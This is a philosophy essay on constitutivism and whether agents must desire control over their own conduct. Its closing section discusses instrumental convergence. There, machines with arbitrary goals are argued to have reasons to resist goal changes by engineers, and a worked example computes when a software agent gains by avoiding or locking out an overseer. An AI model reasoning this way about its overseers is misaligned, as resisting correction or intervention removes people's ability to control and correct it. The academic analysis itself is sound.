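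Principles also differ from desires in what happens when someone acts against them. A woman who wants to stay in bed and wants even more to catch her train does nothing wrong by getting up. But if she intends to catch the train and can't be bothered to get up, she violates the principle of taking the means to her ends, which still applies however strong her laziness is.

A person can also follow a principle without pursuing it as a goal. A tourist who asks for a kilo of plums in good French follows the rules of French grammar, but her goal is to get plums. Korsgaard's requirement of autonomy likewise concerns how a person acts, and someone can meet it while wanting only to catch a train.

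Korsgaard complicates this by saying that anyone who tries to act is trying to constitute herself as an agent, and so is trying to conform to the principles of action. This sounds like an aim that all agents share. Chappell (2010) raises a related worry in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*. Asked why you give to famine relief, you would normally say "To help the starving", whereas Korsgaard's answer seems to be "As part of my self-constitution". Chappell suggests that Korsgaard can accept both answers, because the first gives your goal and the second describes the form of your action.

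If so, you are trying to constitute yourself as an agent in roughly the way that a man building a shed is trying to put up something that will stand, though he may never have thought about it in those terms. One could still call this a desire in the broad sense, but it would be a desire to be the one who does this particular thing. Clark's point about searchers would block the inference from that desire to a standing desire for control.

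Restating her view in 2019, Korsgaard said that a thing must meet its constitutive standards to some extent to be that kind of thing at all. A shed can meet the standards for sheds only if somebody builds it, but an agent, she said, *makes herself* an agent by conforming to the standards for agents. She admitted in a note that her account needs a modification to deal with Davidson's climber, but she set the problem aside. So far, then, principles have not explained the "right way" of causing an action any better than desires did.

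### Acting badly on principle

Clark objected to Velleman that if autonomy is a condition of acting, every action succeeds. Korsgaard faces much the same objection. If nobody can act without following the principles of practical reason, then nobody can act against them, but people do so every day.

Korsgaard answers that conformity comes in degrees. A house has to shelter people, but one that shelters them badly because its roof leaks is still a house. It stops being one only when it provides hardly any shelter. Likewise, a bad action unifies its agent badly, but it is still an action as long as it unifies the agent to some extent. Korsgaard borrows a list of badly governed souls from Plato's *Republic*. Their ruling principles are honour, prudence, doing whatever one wants, and a single obsession.

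Her example of a person who does whatever he wants is Jeremy, a student who keeps abandoning one impulse for the next. He sits down to revise for an exam, but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window, but before he can look at it he meets a friend and goes with him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having his beer, in too much pain to study.

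Garnett doubts that Jeremy lacks unity in the sense the argument requires. Jeremy's principle is to act on his strongest current desire, and he follows it all evening. If the book were a rare edition that his father had always wanted, and Jeremy were in love with Neil, he would have good reasons for each change of plan and still end up at home with a headache. Garnett also points out that Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. Having any principle of choice unifies a person enough to count as an agent, but the argument from particularistic willing doesn't show that agents must also aim at a more harmonious kind of unity.

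Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, finds a deeper conflict between Korsgaard's justification of morality and her explanation of bad action. Korsgaard justifies morality by arguing that the law of an autonomous will is the categorical imperative, but she explains bad action by saying that people can choose the wrong law. If the categorical imperative is the law that makes a person autonomous, nobody can autonomously choose a different one. Pauer-Studer also thinks it strange to call evil a failure of unity, since people who do evil often plan it with great care. Chappell defends Korsgaard by arguing that the wicked are less effective in life than in fiction, citing Hitler, who at least in his later years stayed in bed until ten and spent his afternoons asleep. Even if that were generally true, one well-organised villain would be enough to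 support Pauer-Studer's objection.

Pauer-Studer's own solution is to make the categorical imperative constitutive of taking part in morality rather than of agency itself. A chess player who moves a pawn sideways once has broken a rule, but one who keeps doing it is no longer playing chess. Similarly, a person who rejected the categorical imperative altogether might no longer be a moral agent, though she could still act. This allows villains to count as agents, but it gives up Korsgaard's hope of showing that we bind ourselves to morality simply by acting.

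Sharon Street requires much less of agents than Korsgaard does. As Katsafanas reports her view, anyone who values an end must also value what they fully realise is a necessary means to it, because otherwise they would only be wishing for it. Street thinks the nature of valuing commits us only to coherence among our values. Someone whose values cohered perfectly might place very little value on controlling their own conduct.

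### Bratman's planners

Korsgaard also thinks that agents have to stay unified over time. She discusses Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, a socialist who expects to inherit land and grow conservative. He signs a contract that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard says he is at war with his future self and fails as an agent. That seems harsh, because even a very good person might have to take precautions if she had evidence that her character was about to collapse, as Garnett notes.

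Michael Bratman would reach a milder verdict. He says that Ulysses, who has his sailors tie him to the mast, manages himself over time but does not govern himself while the sirens are singing. Bratman can therefore say that someone has acted without governing himself. Korsgaard recalls asking him whether an intention that came from a hypnotist's suggestion would be as much a person's own as any other, and he said that it would. She would require more for an intention to be a person's own. In *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, Korsgaard (2014) contrasts two views of agency. On one, someone is an agent when certain of her mental states cause her movements, and on the other, she becomes an agent by following certain laws. Korsgaard argues that a full account needs both.

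Bratman's theory begins with plans. Someone who intends to visit her sister on Friday has settled what she will do that day, so she has to work out how to get there and can stop considering invitations for that evening. A desire doesn't settle this. She can want to be in both Leeds and Paris on Friday, but according to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), she can't intend both. She can also want something without intending to do anything about it, but if she intends an end, she is under rational pressure to intend the means.

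Some plans concern how to plan. A divorced father, for example, might have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge when he decides where the children will spend Christmas. Bratman calls such policies self-governing. He thinks they can represent where the father stands, as a passing wish can't, because they tie together what he does from one year to the next. On this account, the father doesn't need a further desire to endorse his policies, which gives Bratman an alternative to Frankfurt's endless hierarchy of desires about desires.

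Following the norms of planning is useful in general, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with breaking them when no harm will come of it. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman answers that the norms track conditions of self-governance. A woman who plans to be in both Leeds and Paris at the same time has no settled view about where to be, so she has nothing definite to guide her.

This gives her a reason to follow the norms only if she cares about governing herself. A constitutivist would say all agents must care about it, but Bratman says the end of governing oneself over time is "not essential to agency". He calls it "rationally self-sustaining", meaning roughly that someone who already has the end and reflects on it together with her norms of planning will find that they support one another, so she can keep the end in good conscience. Someone who never had it may be missing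 something valuable, but she is still an agent.

*Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* is therefore evidence against the claim that agents need a desire for self-control, and it comes from a philosopher who values self-control highly. The end he describes closely resembles that desire, but it doesn't meet part (ii) of Katsafanas's definition of a constitutive aim, because aiming at self-governance isn't part of what makes a being an agent.

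One might object that an end can support itself too easily. A miser's love of money does so, since whenever he considers giving it up, he thinks of what that would cost him. Bratman can reply that the miser's other commitments don't depend on his love of money, whereas a planner already relies on norms that make better sense if she cares about governing herself. *On self-governance over time* (2021) raises a more specific objection. It accepts that governing oneself at a given moment can support norms such as taking the means to one's ends, but doubts that self-governance *over time* can support a norm of stability. A man who abandons an evening course halfway through because it bores him may have governed himself both when he enrolled and when he quit, and it isn't clear what else he should have done to govern himself over time. If this objection succeeds, it weakens Bratman's case for some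 norms of planning, but it doesn't show that every agent has the end of self-governance.

### Katsafanas on approval and resistance

Katsafanas returns to the idea that action has aims. He thinks it has two, and he derives one from deliberation and the other from the structure of human drives.

He begins with the difference between deliberately snubbing someone and avoiding him out of an anxiety that one hasn't noticed. On his view, a person is active in producing her action if and only if

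- (a) she approves of it, and
- (b) knowing more about the motives behind it would not undermine her approval.

Suppose Ruth stays away from a colleague's party because she envies him, but thinks she is doing so because she needs an early night. If she would be ashamed of staying away once she learned her real motive, she was not fully active, even though she approved at the time. She was fully active if the discovery would not bother her and she would still be glad that she stayed at home.

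Katsafanas then argues, along Kantian lines, that people who deliberate have to assume they are free, and that this commits them to aiming at activity of this kind. He concludes that activity is the constitutive aim of *reflective* action. He doesn't claim that everything people do has this aim, so someone who scratches an itch without thinking needn't have it.

Of the aims in these rival theories, this one is closest to a desire to control one's own conduct, but a person can have either approval or control without the other. A man led around a dance floor by a better dancer may happily leave control to her and approve of every step, and nothing he could learn about his motives would change his mind. Killmister's saboteur, who misses her job interview on purpose, controls what she does but disapproves of why she does it.

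The aim of activity doesn't favour any particular course of action, because people approve of all sorts of things. Katsafanas derives a more specific aim from Friedrich Nietzsche's account of drives. A drive has an aim, which is a characteristic kind of activity, and an object, which is only an occasion for that activity. The sex drive aims at sexual activity and may take a particular person as its object for a time, but getting that object doesn't end the drive. It keeps prompting the person to look for new objects, which bring new obstacles. Katsafanas concludes that whoever acts on a drive aims to meet and overcome resistance, as well as to reach some particular end. He takes this to be what Nietzsche means by "the will to power". As an example, he says he aimed to write his own chapter on constitutivism in a way that would give him difficulties to overcome.

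That may be true of someone writing a philosophy chapter, but it is harder to believe of someone taking a lift to the fourth floor or an aspirin for a headache. Katsafanas admits that the claim is counterintuitive but says that research on human motivation supports it. Even if it does, the argument depends on our having drives, so it would not apply to an agent whose motives ended when it got what it wanted. Overcoming resistance is also different from controlling oneself. A mountaineer looking for a harder route wants something to struggle against, but she may not care whether any of the resistance comes from within her.

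Katsafanas himself raises a version of the dilemma that Lindeman attributes to Setiya and Enoch, and illustrates it with driving. If driving were, by its nature, operating a vehicle while aiming to obey the traffic laws, it would follow that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights. But people can drive without caring about the law, so the conclusion would rest on a bad definition. He thinks constitutivists are often tempted to begin with a thin notion of action, which everyone accepts, and then slip into a richer one when they derive reasons from it, and he accuses Velleman of doing this. Velleman's arguments might show that agents want *some* knowledge of what they are doing, but his theory requires them to want as much as possible. The first desire doesn't imply the second, since someone can take an interest in the Second World War, for example, and be satisfied with one popular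 history.

The same question applies to Katsafanas's second aim. Even if people always want some resistance, it doesn't follow that they have more reason to do what offers more of it.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith avoids claims about what ordinary agents want. He asks which desires a *fully rational* agent would have, and proposes to find out by adjusting our judgements about particular cases and our general principles until they fit together. In 2010 he tentatively suggested a desire that there be as much happiness as possible. In later papers he argued for desires to help others exercise their rational capacities and not to interfere with their doing so. The argument goes roughly like this:

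1. An agent is a being that can find out what the world is like and use this knowledge to satisfy its desires. An ideal agent has both capacities to the full and exercises them.
2. Desires can get in the way of knowledge, as when someone believes a thing because she wishes it were true. So an ideal agent must have an overriding desire not to interfere with her own thinking.
3. Thinking takes time, and she depends on her later self to carry on with it. So she must also want to help make sure that she will have the capacities she needs.
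4. It would be arbitrary for her to care in this way about her own capacities and nobody else's.
5. So she wants to help all agents to exercise their rational capacities, and not to interfere with them.

Smith then holds that what you have reason to do depends on what your ideal counterpart would want you to do. If all ideal agents want to help and not to interfere, we all have reasons to do so.

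Step 4 is the hardest to accept. The ideal agent cares about her later self's capacities because her own thinking depends on them, but her thinking doesn't depend in the same way on a distant stranger's capacities. Smith could answer that people constantly rely on what others have found out, but this would extend the ideal agent's concern to others only as far as she relies on them.

Steps 1 to 3 matter more to the question of whether agents must want self-control. A desire not to let one's wishes distort one's thinking, together with a desire to keep one's capacities in good order, comes fairly close to wanting self-control. But only the ideal agent must have these desires. Leffler (2019) notes that constitutivists appeal to features of agency that may be "actual or ideal", and an actual agent may lack features that an ideal one has. For example, a gambler who throws away his bank statements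 unopened is interfering with his own knowledge, and may have no wish to stop. On Smith's view he has a reason to open them, but he is clearly someone who acts even if he doesn't want to stop.

The desires that Smith attributes to an ideal agent also concern what the agent does to others. Such an agent wants not to interfere with other people's thinking, which is different from wanting them not to interfere with hers.

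### A goal or a standard

Velleman and Katsafanas both say that action "aims" at something, and both mean that the agent has a goal. Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, argues that constitutivists should not understand aims in this way. There are two things one might mean by saying that A constitutively aims at C, where A is action or an attitude such as belief:

- *Goal*: whenever someone does A, her pursuit of C regulates what she does.
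- *Standard*: it is in the nature of A that an instance of A is correct if and only if it achieves C.

Many epistemologists have the standard in mind when they say that belief aims at truth. Ralph Wedgwood remarks that beliefs "are not little archers". On this reading, a belief is correct if true and incorrect if false, whether or not the believer was pursuing the truth.

Singh first argues that goals can't explain why reasons have any authority. We can often ignore the rules of chess and etiquette without going wrong in any serious way, but morality and evidence seem to have a stronger claim on us. If every agent had an inclination towards self-understanding, this would explain why a certain standard of success applied to everyone, in the sense of getting what one was after, but not why anyone ought to meet it. Katsafanas fills the gap with his Success principle, which he describes as so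 modest that people who disagree about everything else in ethics can accept it. Singh replies that the principle is already a claim about what people have reason to do, so a theorist who begins with it has taken some authority for granted and can't claim to have explained where authority comes from.

Singh's second argument concerns belief, and it is more troubling for Velleman because belief was his model for a constitutive aim. Nishi Shah had observed that when you consider whether to believe that it is raining, you consider only whether it *is* raining, not whether the belief would be comforting. This is hard to explain if belief aims at truth because a disposition towards truth regulates it. A disposition strong enough to exclude every other influence would prevent wishful thinking, which plainly occurs. One weak enough to allow wishful thinking doesn't explain why comfort never counts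 when you are deliberating. Velleman found Shah's argument convincing and gave up the goal reading for belief, although he continued to apply it to action.

Saying that the disposition is strong while we deliberate and weak otherwise would describe the difference without explaining it. Singh thinks the same difficulty arises for fear. When someone asks herself whether to be afraid of a dog, she asks whether it is dangerous, yet people are often afraid of dogs they know to be harmless.

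Shah's observation also counts against conscious control as a standard for action. A person wondering whether to believe something asks whether it is true. But a woman wondering whether to phone her former husband at midnight asks whether the call would upset him or whether she would regret it, not whether it would be under her conscious control. So the best evidence that truth is the standard for belief has no counterpart supporting control as the standard for action. She might at least ask whether phoning him would make sense, which gives the intelligibility aim an advantage.

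Singh's third argument, which is less persuasive, is that a goal belongs to the agent and not to her action, so a theory based on goals doesn't find the source of reasons in action itself. A constitutivist can reply that an agent's pursuit of the goal is part of what makes her behaviour an action. Singh answers that something can partly constitute a thing and still lie outside it, as his relationships may partly constitute who he is. But not everyone will object to reasons lying outside actions in that sense.

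Singh would replace goals with commitments. He thinks that to believe it is raining is to represent this as true and to commit oneself to its truth, and that the commitment creates the standard the belief has to meet. He borrows the idea from Ruth Chang, who thinks that people can create reasons by an act of will, as when they commit themselves to a friend or a project. He only sketches how this would work for action, suggesting that the agent represents what she is doing as intelligible. He admits that creating reasons in this way is "a form of conjuration". Readers who found it hard to see how a goal could have authority may find it just as hard to see how an act of will could.

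But one can accept Singh's distinction without accepting his theory of commitment, and it affects the argument for a necessary desire directly. Consider this inference:

1. Every action aims at conscious control.
2. So everyone who acts wants conscious control.

The inference is sound if an aim is a goal and "wants" covers every state that moves a person, but it fails if an aim is a standard. A false assertion is presumably incorrect even when it comes from a liar, who wants what he says to be false. Likewise, if knowing what one is doing were a standard for action, a man who drinks in order not to know what he is doing would fall short of it, but it wouldn't follow that some part of him wanted to meet it.

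A defender of the necessary desire might say that Singh's commitments are desires in the broad sense, since they presumably influence what people do. Singh would disagree, because he thinks willing must be more than having another motive. We can feel estranged from our motives, but he thinks we can't be estranged from our wills in the same way. Even if he is wrong about that, the commitment he describes is to an action's being intelligible, not to controlling it.

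But Velleman wanted the aim to explain behaviour, such as your stopping on Fifth Avenue when you forget why you are there. On the standard reading, the aim can explain this only if you notice that you are falling short of the standard and mind. So there is still a case for thinking that people who stop have a goal of some kind, but it rests on how people behave, not on what the word "action" means.

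In the table, "desire" has the broad sense that covers every motivational state.

| Account | What it makes necessary | Is it a desire? | Is its object self-control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velleman, 1996 | An aim of conscious control, at least in full-blooded action | Yes | Yes |
| Velleman, from 2000 | An aim of doing what makes sense | Yes | No, control is a by-product |
| Korsgaard | Principles of efficacy and autonomy | No | No, though following them is a kind of self-government |
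| Street | Coherence among one's values | No | No |
| Bratman | For planning agents, plans that answer to norms of consistency and coherence | No, intentions differ from ordinary desires | No, and the end of self-governance is optional |
| Katsafanas, on reflective action | An aim of acting in ways one would still approve of if one knew one's motives | Yes | Nearly, but approval can come without control |
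| Katsafanas, on drives | An aim of meeting and overcoming resistance | Yes | No |
| Smith | For ideal agents only, desires to help and not to interfere with the exercise of rational capacities | Yes | In part, since the agent's own capacities are included |
| Singh | A commitment to the action's being intelligible | No, on his view of the will | No |

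## 2006 onwards: whether a being without the aim would lack anything

Constitutivists disagree about what every agent must have, but David Enoch argues that none of them can derive reasons from it. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he introduces the shmagent, a being very similar to an agent but without whatever aim is constitutive of agency. If a philosopher tells the shmagent that it can't count as an agent without the aim, it replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." It is happy to perform "shmactions", which are just like actions but lack the aim.

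### Why be an agent?

Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that action has a constitutive aim and even that norms follow from it. His argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Chess has a constitutive aim, which determines which moves are correct in chess.
2. That a move is correct in chess gives someone a reason to make it only if she has a reason to play chess.
3. Agency is like chess in this respect, so its norms give someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent and not a shmagent.
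4. The norms of agency can't supply that reason, because they have no force until she has it.
5. So at least one reason comes from somewhere other than the nature of agency, and constitutivism can't be the whole story about reasons.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) illustrates step 2 with a chess player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should leave the building.

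It is easy to run together two questions that the shmagent raises:

- Why should anyone care about being an agent?
- Could there be a being that does nearly everything agents do, but without the aim?

Enoch's argument is mainly about whether we have reason to care about being agents. If it works, it is a problem for attempts to derive morality from agency, but it doesn't show that any agent lacks the aim of conscious control, because people can have an aim without having a reason to have it. The possibility of a being without the aim is a more serious threat to Velleman's 1996 claim, because if such a being acted, acting would not require the aim.

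### Asking from inside

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, rejects the comparison with chess in step 3. A chess player can stop and consider whether to go on playing, and her thinking about this is not a move in chess. Ferrero argues that nobody can step outside agency like this. He says agency has the "largest jurisdiction", because playing chess, giving it up and taking up the violin are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection, because someone who wonders whether to remain an agent is weighing reasons for and against doing something, which is what agents do. So a shmagent that sincerely demanded a reason to become an agent would already be an agent.

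Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents. They fall asleep, faint and die, and they can bring these things about on purpose, but a man deciding whether to take a sleeping pill is still exercising his agency. Ferrero also accepts that some beings could be wholly indifferent to the standards of agency. One of them might even produce the sounds of the shmagent's speech, but he thinks this would be no more of a challenge than a parrot reciting it.

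Enoch suggested that a shmagent might take part in agency under protest, as a person can play chess half-heartedly. Ferrero replies that someone who only goes through the motions of chess is pretending to play, and pretending is itself intentional. Someone who tried only to go through the motions of agency would therefore really be exercising it.

Silverstein also thinks that Enoch's objection fails, but not because agency is inescapable. He can't leave his office without doing something in it, such as standing up, but "My office is not Alcatraz." Similarly, people have to act to put themselves to sleep, but they still fall asleep. He thinks it matters more who is asking whether to remain an agent. An agent might ask this when she is choosing between a local and a general anaesthetic, for example. Her question makes sense, and the norms of agency can settle it without losing their authority,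 even if they require her to be unconscious for an hour.

Silverstein thinks that if a non-agent asks why it should be an agent, there is nothing to answer, because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to do anything. For example, he becomes an agent again when he wakes up in the morning, but he had no reason to wake up while he was asleep. He argues that calling what non-agents do "shmaction" doesn't give them reasons, just as saying that rocks perform "ractions" wouldn't give rocks reasons.

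Enoch returned to the challenge in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), largely in response to Velleman, who had defended constitutivism along similar lines. Enoch grants that we can't help being agents but denies that this matters. In his view, the fact that you can't help doing something is no better a ground for thinking you should do it than the fact that you do it. A man who can't stop biting his nails doesn't thereby have a reason to bite them. Enoch also denies that he needs an actual shmagent who can state its position without contradicting itself. In a passage quoted in Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), he calls the sceptic "the embodiment of a problem we face, because of our commitments". If he is right, catching the shmagent in a contradiction doesn't solve the problem.

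Enoch seems right that inescapability doesn't justify anything by itself. Ferrero can agree, because he argued only that nobody can challenge agency from outside it. A constitutivist still has to explain where the authority of agency's norms comes from. Silverstein suggests that being a reason might just consist in bearing on action's constitutive aim in the right way. Anyone with the aim would then have the reasons that go with it, even without a further reason to be an agent. This would block step 3, but only if agents do have the aim.

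### Petra's piano

Suppose Petra wants her grandmother's piano in her third-floor flat by Saturday. She compares carrying it up the stairs with hoisting it through a window, and chooses the stairs. Then she discovers that she measured the landing wrongly, and changes to the hoist. When a neighbour asks why she is taking the window out, she truthfully says that the piano won't go round the landing. But she has no inclination towards conscious control. She never holds back from doing something until she has accepted that she will do it, and accepting it never adds to her motive.

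Without the aim, Petra's inclination towards control would have a strength of 0 in the numerical illustration of Velleman's 1996 account. With the same threshold of 4, a desire of strength 3 to ring the hoist company would never get her to ring, and a desire of strength 5 always would. Accepting that she would ring would make no difference, because it would only be a forecast.

On Velleman's model, then, Petra can't do something *because* she has decided to do it. This would be a serious lack. She couldn't choose between two equally good hoist companies by settling on one. Her plan for Saturday wouldn't keep her going when she felt less keen on the piano, and it would be doubtful whether she had a plan at all.

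But something else might lead her to carry out her plans. If Setiya is right that an intention is both a belief and a motive, then when Petra decides to use the hoist, her intention moves her to use it and also lets her tell the neighbour what she is doing. She doesn't also need to want to control her own conduct. She would then be hard to distinguish from anyone else moving a piano. A difference might appear only when nothing else depended on her knowing what she was doing. Suppose she forgot why she was carrying a screwdriver into the bedroom. She would stop to think about it if forgetting might put the piano at risk, but otherwise forgetting wouldn't trouble her.

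Philosophers could say three things about Petra:

- *She is impossible.* Nobody could plan, correct her mistakes and explain what she is doing without the inclination.
- *She only behaves.* There could be someone like her, but nothing she did would be an action.
- *She acts.* There could be someone like her, and she would be acting when she hoisted the piano, so the constitutive claim is false.

Silverstein's argument supports the view that a shmagent, a being without the aim, is impossible. If the aim explains the other interesting features of agents, a shmagent would lack those features too. He compares the shmagent to a game that is supposedly just like chess, except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. Ferrero makes a similar point with a joke in which someone describes the telegraph as a very long dog that wags its tail in Springfield when you pat its head in Boston,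 then says that radio works the same way, but without the dog.

This is a fair reply to Enoch, who had granted the constitutivists their theories of action. But someone who doubts that agents need an inclination towards control hasn't granted those theories, and Setiya's account describes how intentions might work without such an inclination. Silverstein adds that a shmagent would at best resemble Frankfurt's wanton, and would be incapable of intentional action. Frankfurt allowed, however, that wantons can reason about how to get what they want, and Petra does at least this kind of reasoning.

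### A dispute about a word

Velleman might say instead that Petra's hoisting of the piano is only behaviour, not full-blooded action. Someone could then ask what the hoisting lacks. If he could answer only that it lacks the inclination towards control, he would have made his claim true by definition, without discovering anything about action.

Ferrero distinguishes the concept of agency, which everyone in the debate shares, from rival conceptions of it, such as Velleman's and Korsgaard's. The shared concept connects agency with choice, intention and open alternatives. Ferrero describes full-fledged agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons, and to ask for and give such reasons. One can therefore read the shmagent as giving up only the word "agent" and claiming that it can choose, intend and give reasons without the aim that some philosopher's theory requires.

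Ferrero says that a shmagent of this kind does not threaten constitutivism in general. That is true, because a different conception of agency might survive, but the shmagent does threaten the particular theory it rejects. Petra seems to fit the shared concept of agency. If she is possible, an agent need not aim at conscious control.

Velleman could avoid merely defining a word by arguing, as he might about Ben on Fifth Avenue, that the aim explains abilities such as choosing between alternatives and keeping to a commitment. But this might not be enough. People use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and are both tough enough to carve finely. Explaining jadeite's toughness by its structure would not show that nephrite isn't jade. Similarly, an inclination towards control might explain how human beings keep to their commitments, while something else explains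 how Petra keeps to hers. It would then be arbitrary to say that only the human beings act, so Velleman needs to show that nothing else *could* explain these abilities.

Denying that Petra is an agent would also be awkward for a constitutivist. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, quotes Peter Railton's remark that dismissing someone who violates the norms of agency as "not one of us" is "xenophobia, not criticism". If Petra isn't an agent, those norms don't apply to her, so they would give nobody grounds for criticising her even if she carelessly dropped the piano on the neighbour's car.

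### Martians, Saturnians and a cat

Leffler thinks Ferrero's defence works against Enoch's original challenge, but that the problem returns with beings that were never agents in the constitutivist's sense. He calls them sophisticated shmagents. They are intelligent, weigh considerations, prefer some courses of action to others, and can say why they acted as they did. They seem to have reasons, but they lack the feature that a constitutivist uses to explain reasons.

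In one of his examples, the Martians do things because of ordinary pairs of beliefs and desires, while the Saturnians have "besires", single states that both represent the world and motivate behaviour. Neither psychology involves the principles that Korsgaard thinks agents must follow. But a Martian can notice that something would be painful, treat this as counting against it, weigh it against other facts and reach a conclusion. It could also ask whether to become the kind of agent Korsgaard describes, without already being one. The Martians certainly appear to be "in the market for reasons", though Silverstein says that non-agents are not.

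Leffler aims these examples at Korsgaard, but they also challenge Velleman's 1996 account. The Martians are what we would be if Davidson's standard story were the whole truth about us. To decide whether they act, we must first decide whether Velleman was right to add to that story.

The Saturnians challenge Velleman's premise that nobody can consciously control her behaviour without aiming to. Suppose a Saturnian has a besire that both represents it as about to put out its hand and pushes it to do so. The Saturnian knows what it is going to do, and this knowledge helps to cause the movement. Velleman thinks conscious control works this way, but the Saturnian doesn't need a separate inclination towards control. He could reply that the besire itself aims at control, but it isn't clear why the besire must aim at anything beyond getting the hand out.

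One weakness in Leffler's argument is that he stipulates what the Martians can do. He says we can always make them more sophisticated, because we are the ones constructing them. But writing an ability into a story doesn't show that a being with the psychology described could have it. The Martians are still a serious example, because many philosophers think human beings are like them. To show that the Martians are impossible, a constitutivist would have to prove those philosophers wrong about us.

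Some philosophers fall back on the view that we *should* be agents of the demanding kind, whether or not we always are. Leffler calls this partial constitutivism, and his main example is Michael Smith's recent theory. He objects that it doesn't settle which norms apply to us. Whether or not he is right, the view doesn't help anyone who thinks that acting requires a certain desire, because if people ought to be agents with that desire, they can presumably act without it.

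A recent defence of constitutivism, which draws on G. W. F. Hegel's account of the will, answers Leffler by limiting the theory to agents whose will lets them step back from their desires and choose which to satisfy. This limit is meant to address the dilemma that Lindeman attributes to Setiya and Enoch, understood as the worry that an aim general enough for every agent to have will be too vague to generate norms. The actions of agents with this kind of will express both their freedom and their understanding of it, and they act well to the extent that the understanding matches the freedom. On this view, a cat that begs for a second breakfast has no such will, so it either isn't an agent in the relevant sense or is subject only to norms for cats. A Martian with such a will would be subject to the same norms as a human being.

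It is less clear that this solves the problem about vagueness. If freedom means only choosing which desires to satisfy, Petra is free whether she uses the stairs or the hoist, so the aim of freedom can't help her decide. If freedom means fully understanding and realising one's nature as a free being, the aim might help her decide, but someone who chooses between two desires needn't be aiming at anything so ambitious. And if the cat acts, though not in the sense the theory covers, acting as such doesn't require the aim.

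### Inescapable for whom?

When philosophers say that agency or its aim is inescapable, they may mean any of these:

- *Human*: no human being can permanently get rid of the aim.
- *Dialectical*: nobody can deliberate about whether to be an agent without exercising agency.
- *Universal*: nothing could be an agent without having the aim.

Velleman's claim about action requires the universal version, which he already distinguishes from the human one. The dialectical version applies to every agent, but it doesn't concern the aim. If Petra asked whether she should acquire an inclination towards conscious control, then by Ferrero's argument she would already be exercising agency. It follows that she already has the inclination only if every agent has it, and Ferrero says explicitly that he isn't defending any particular conception of agency. Evan Tiffany makes a related criticism. He thinks the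 agency that nobody can opt out of may be little more than the ability to act for reasons, while constitutivists derive their norms from something much richer. Leffler replies that this begs the question, because constitutivists deny that any thinner kind of agency matters here. They may be right, but that doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can question agency from outside it.

Ferrero discusses a similar limit on arguments against scepticism about the external world. Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that such arguments can't get from how we must think to how things are. At most, they show that *we* couldn't coherently accept the sceptic's conclusion, and beings with very different minds might be able to. Ferrero isn't sure that arguments about agency have the same limit, but he would be fairly content if they did. His attitude is reasonable if the aim is to answer a person who doubts whether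 she has to care about reasons, since she thinks much as we do. But an argument with this limit wouldn't tell us whether an agent with a very different mind must want control over what it does.

Leffler goes further and says a theory that explains only our reasons is probably false even of us, because we should want one explanation for every being that has reasons. That seems too strong, since an account of how feathers help birds fly can be true even though bats fly without them. But it would be a mistake to conclude that having feathers is part of what it is to fly. Similarly, the fact that humans can't act without wanting conscious control doesn't show that wanting it is part of what it is to act.

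## 2008 onwards: wanting control as a means to other goals

Petra has no inclination towards conscious control, but if forgetting what she was doing might put the piano at risk, she would stop to remember, and would want control as a means to keeping the piano safe. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that nearly all intelligent agents would want certain things as means, however much their ultimate goals differed. They were writing about future artificial agents, but the reasoning applies to anything that chooses means to its ends. If they are right, we might find a desire for control in almost every agent even if none of them needed it in order to act.

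### The same means to different ends

Suppose one machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants to calculate the digits of π. Neither can continue if somebody destroys it, so each has a reason to survive. Each also has a reason to protect its goal. If an engineer made the paperclip machine want to bake cakes instead, there would be fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason not to let her. Omohundro and Bostrom add that more resources and better thinking would help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls such means convergent because agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) would all find them useful.

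An agent that keeps its goals and its ability to act on them keeps control over its future conduct. This kind of control is closer to independence than to conscious control, since an engineer can threaten it even in a machine that knows exactly what it is doing. But conscious control is also useful for most goals, because it is hard to carry out a plan without knowing what one is doing.

Bostrom infers that if something would help agents with a wide range of goals, many of them are likely to pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the time it would take matters more to him than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents have more than one goal. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even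 if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. And an agent that does pursue power may not want very much of it, just as most people want a salary but few want to rule the world.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning also requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. One possible account is that something promotes a goal if it makes achieving that goal more likely.

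### An overseer who steps in

Suppose a software agent has to get a shipment of medicine through customs by Friday. Left alone, it succeeds with probability 0.8. A quarter of the time, at random, an overseer steps in and takes over the paperwork. If she is careless, and succeeds with probability 0.1 when she steps in, the agent's overall chance of success is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625.

This is less than 0.8, so the agent has a reason to avoid intervention. If the overseer is an expert who succeeds with probability 0.9, the overall chance is

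0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.825,

and the agent has a reason to welcome her.

In general, if *p* is the chance of success without intervention, *i* the chance of intervention and *q* the chance of success after it, the overall chance is

(1 − *i*)*p* + *iq* = *p* + *i*(*q* − *p*).

Intervention therefore helps if *q* is greater than *p* and hurts if *q* is smaller. How often intervention occurs affects how much the agent should mind it, but not whether the agent should mind it.

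The agent may do best to put up with even the careless overseer. Her interventions reduce its chance of success by 0.175, to 0.625. If locking her out took so long that its chance fell to 0.6, the agent would do better to leave her alone. This illustrates Gallow's point about billionaires.

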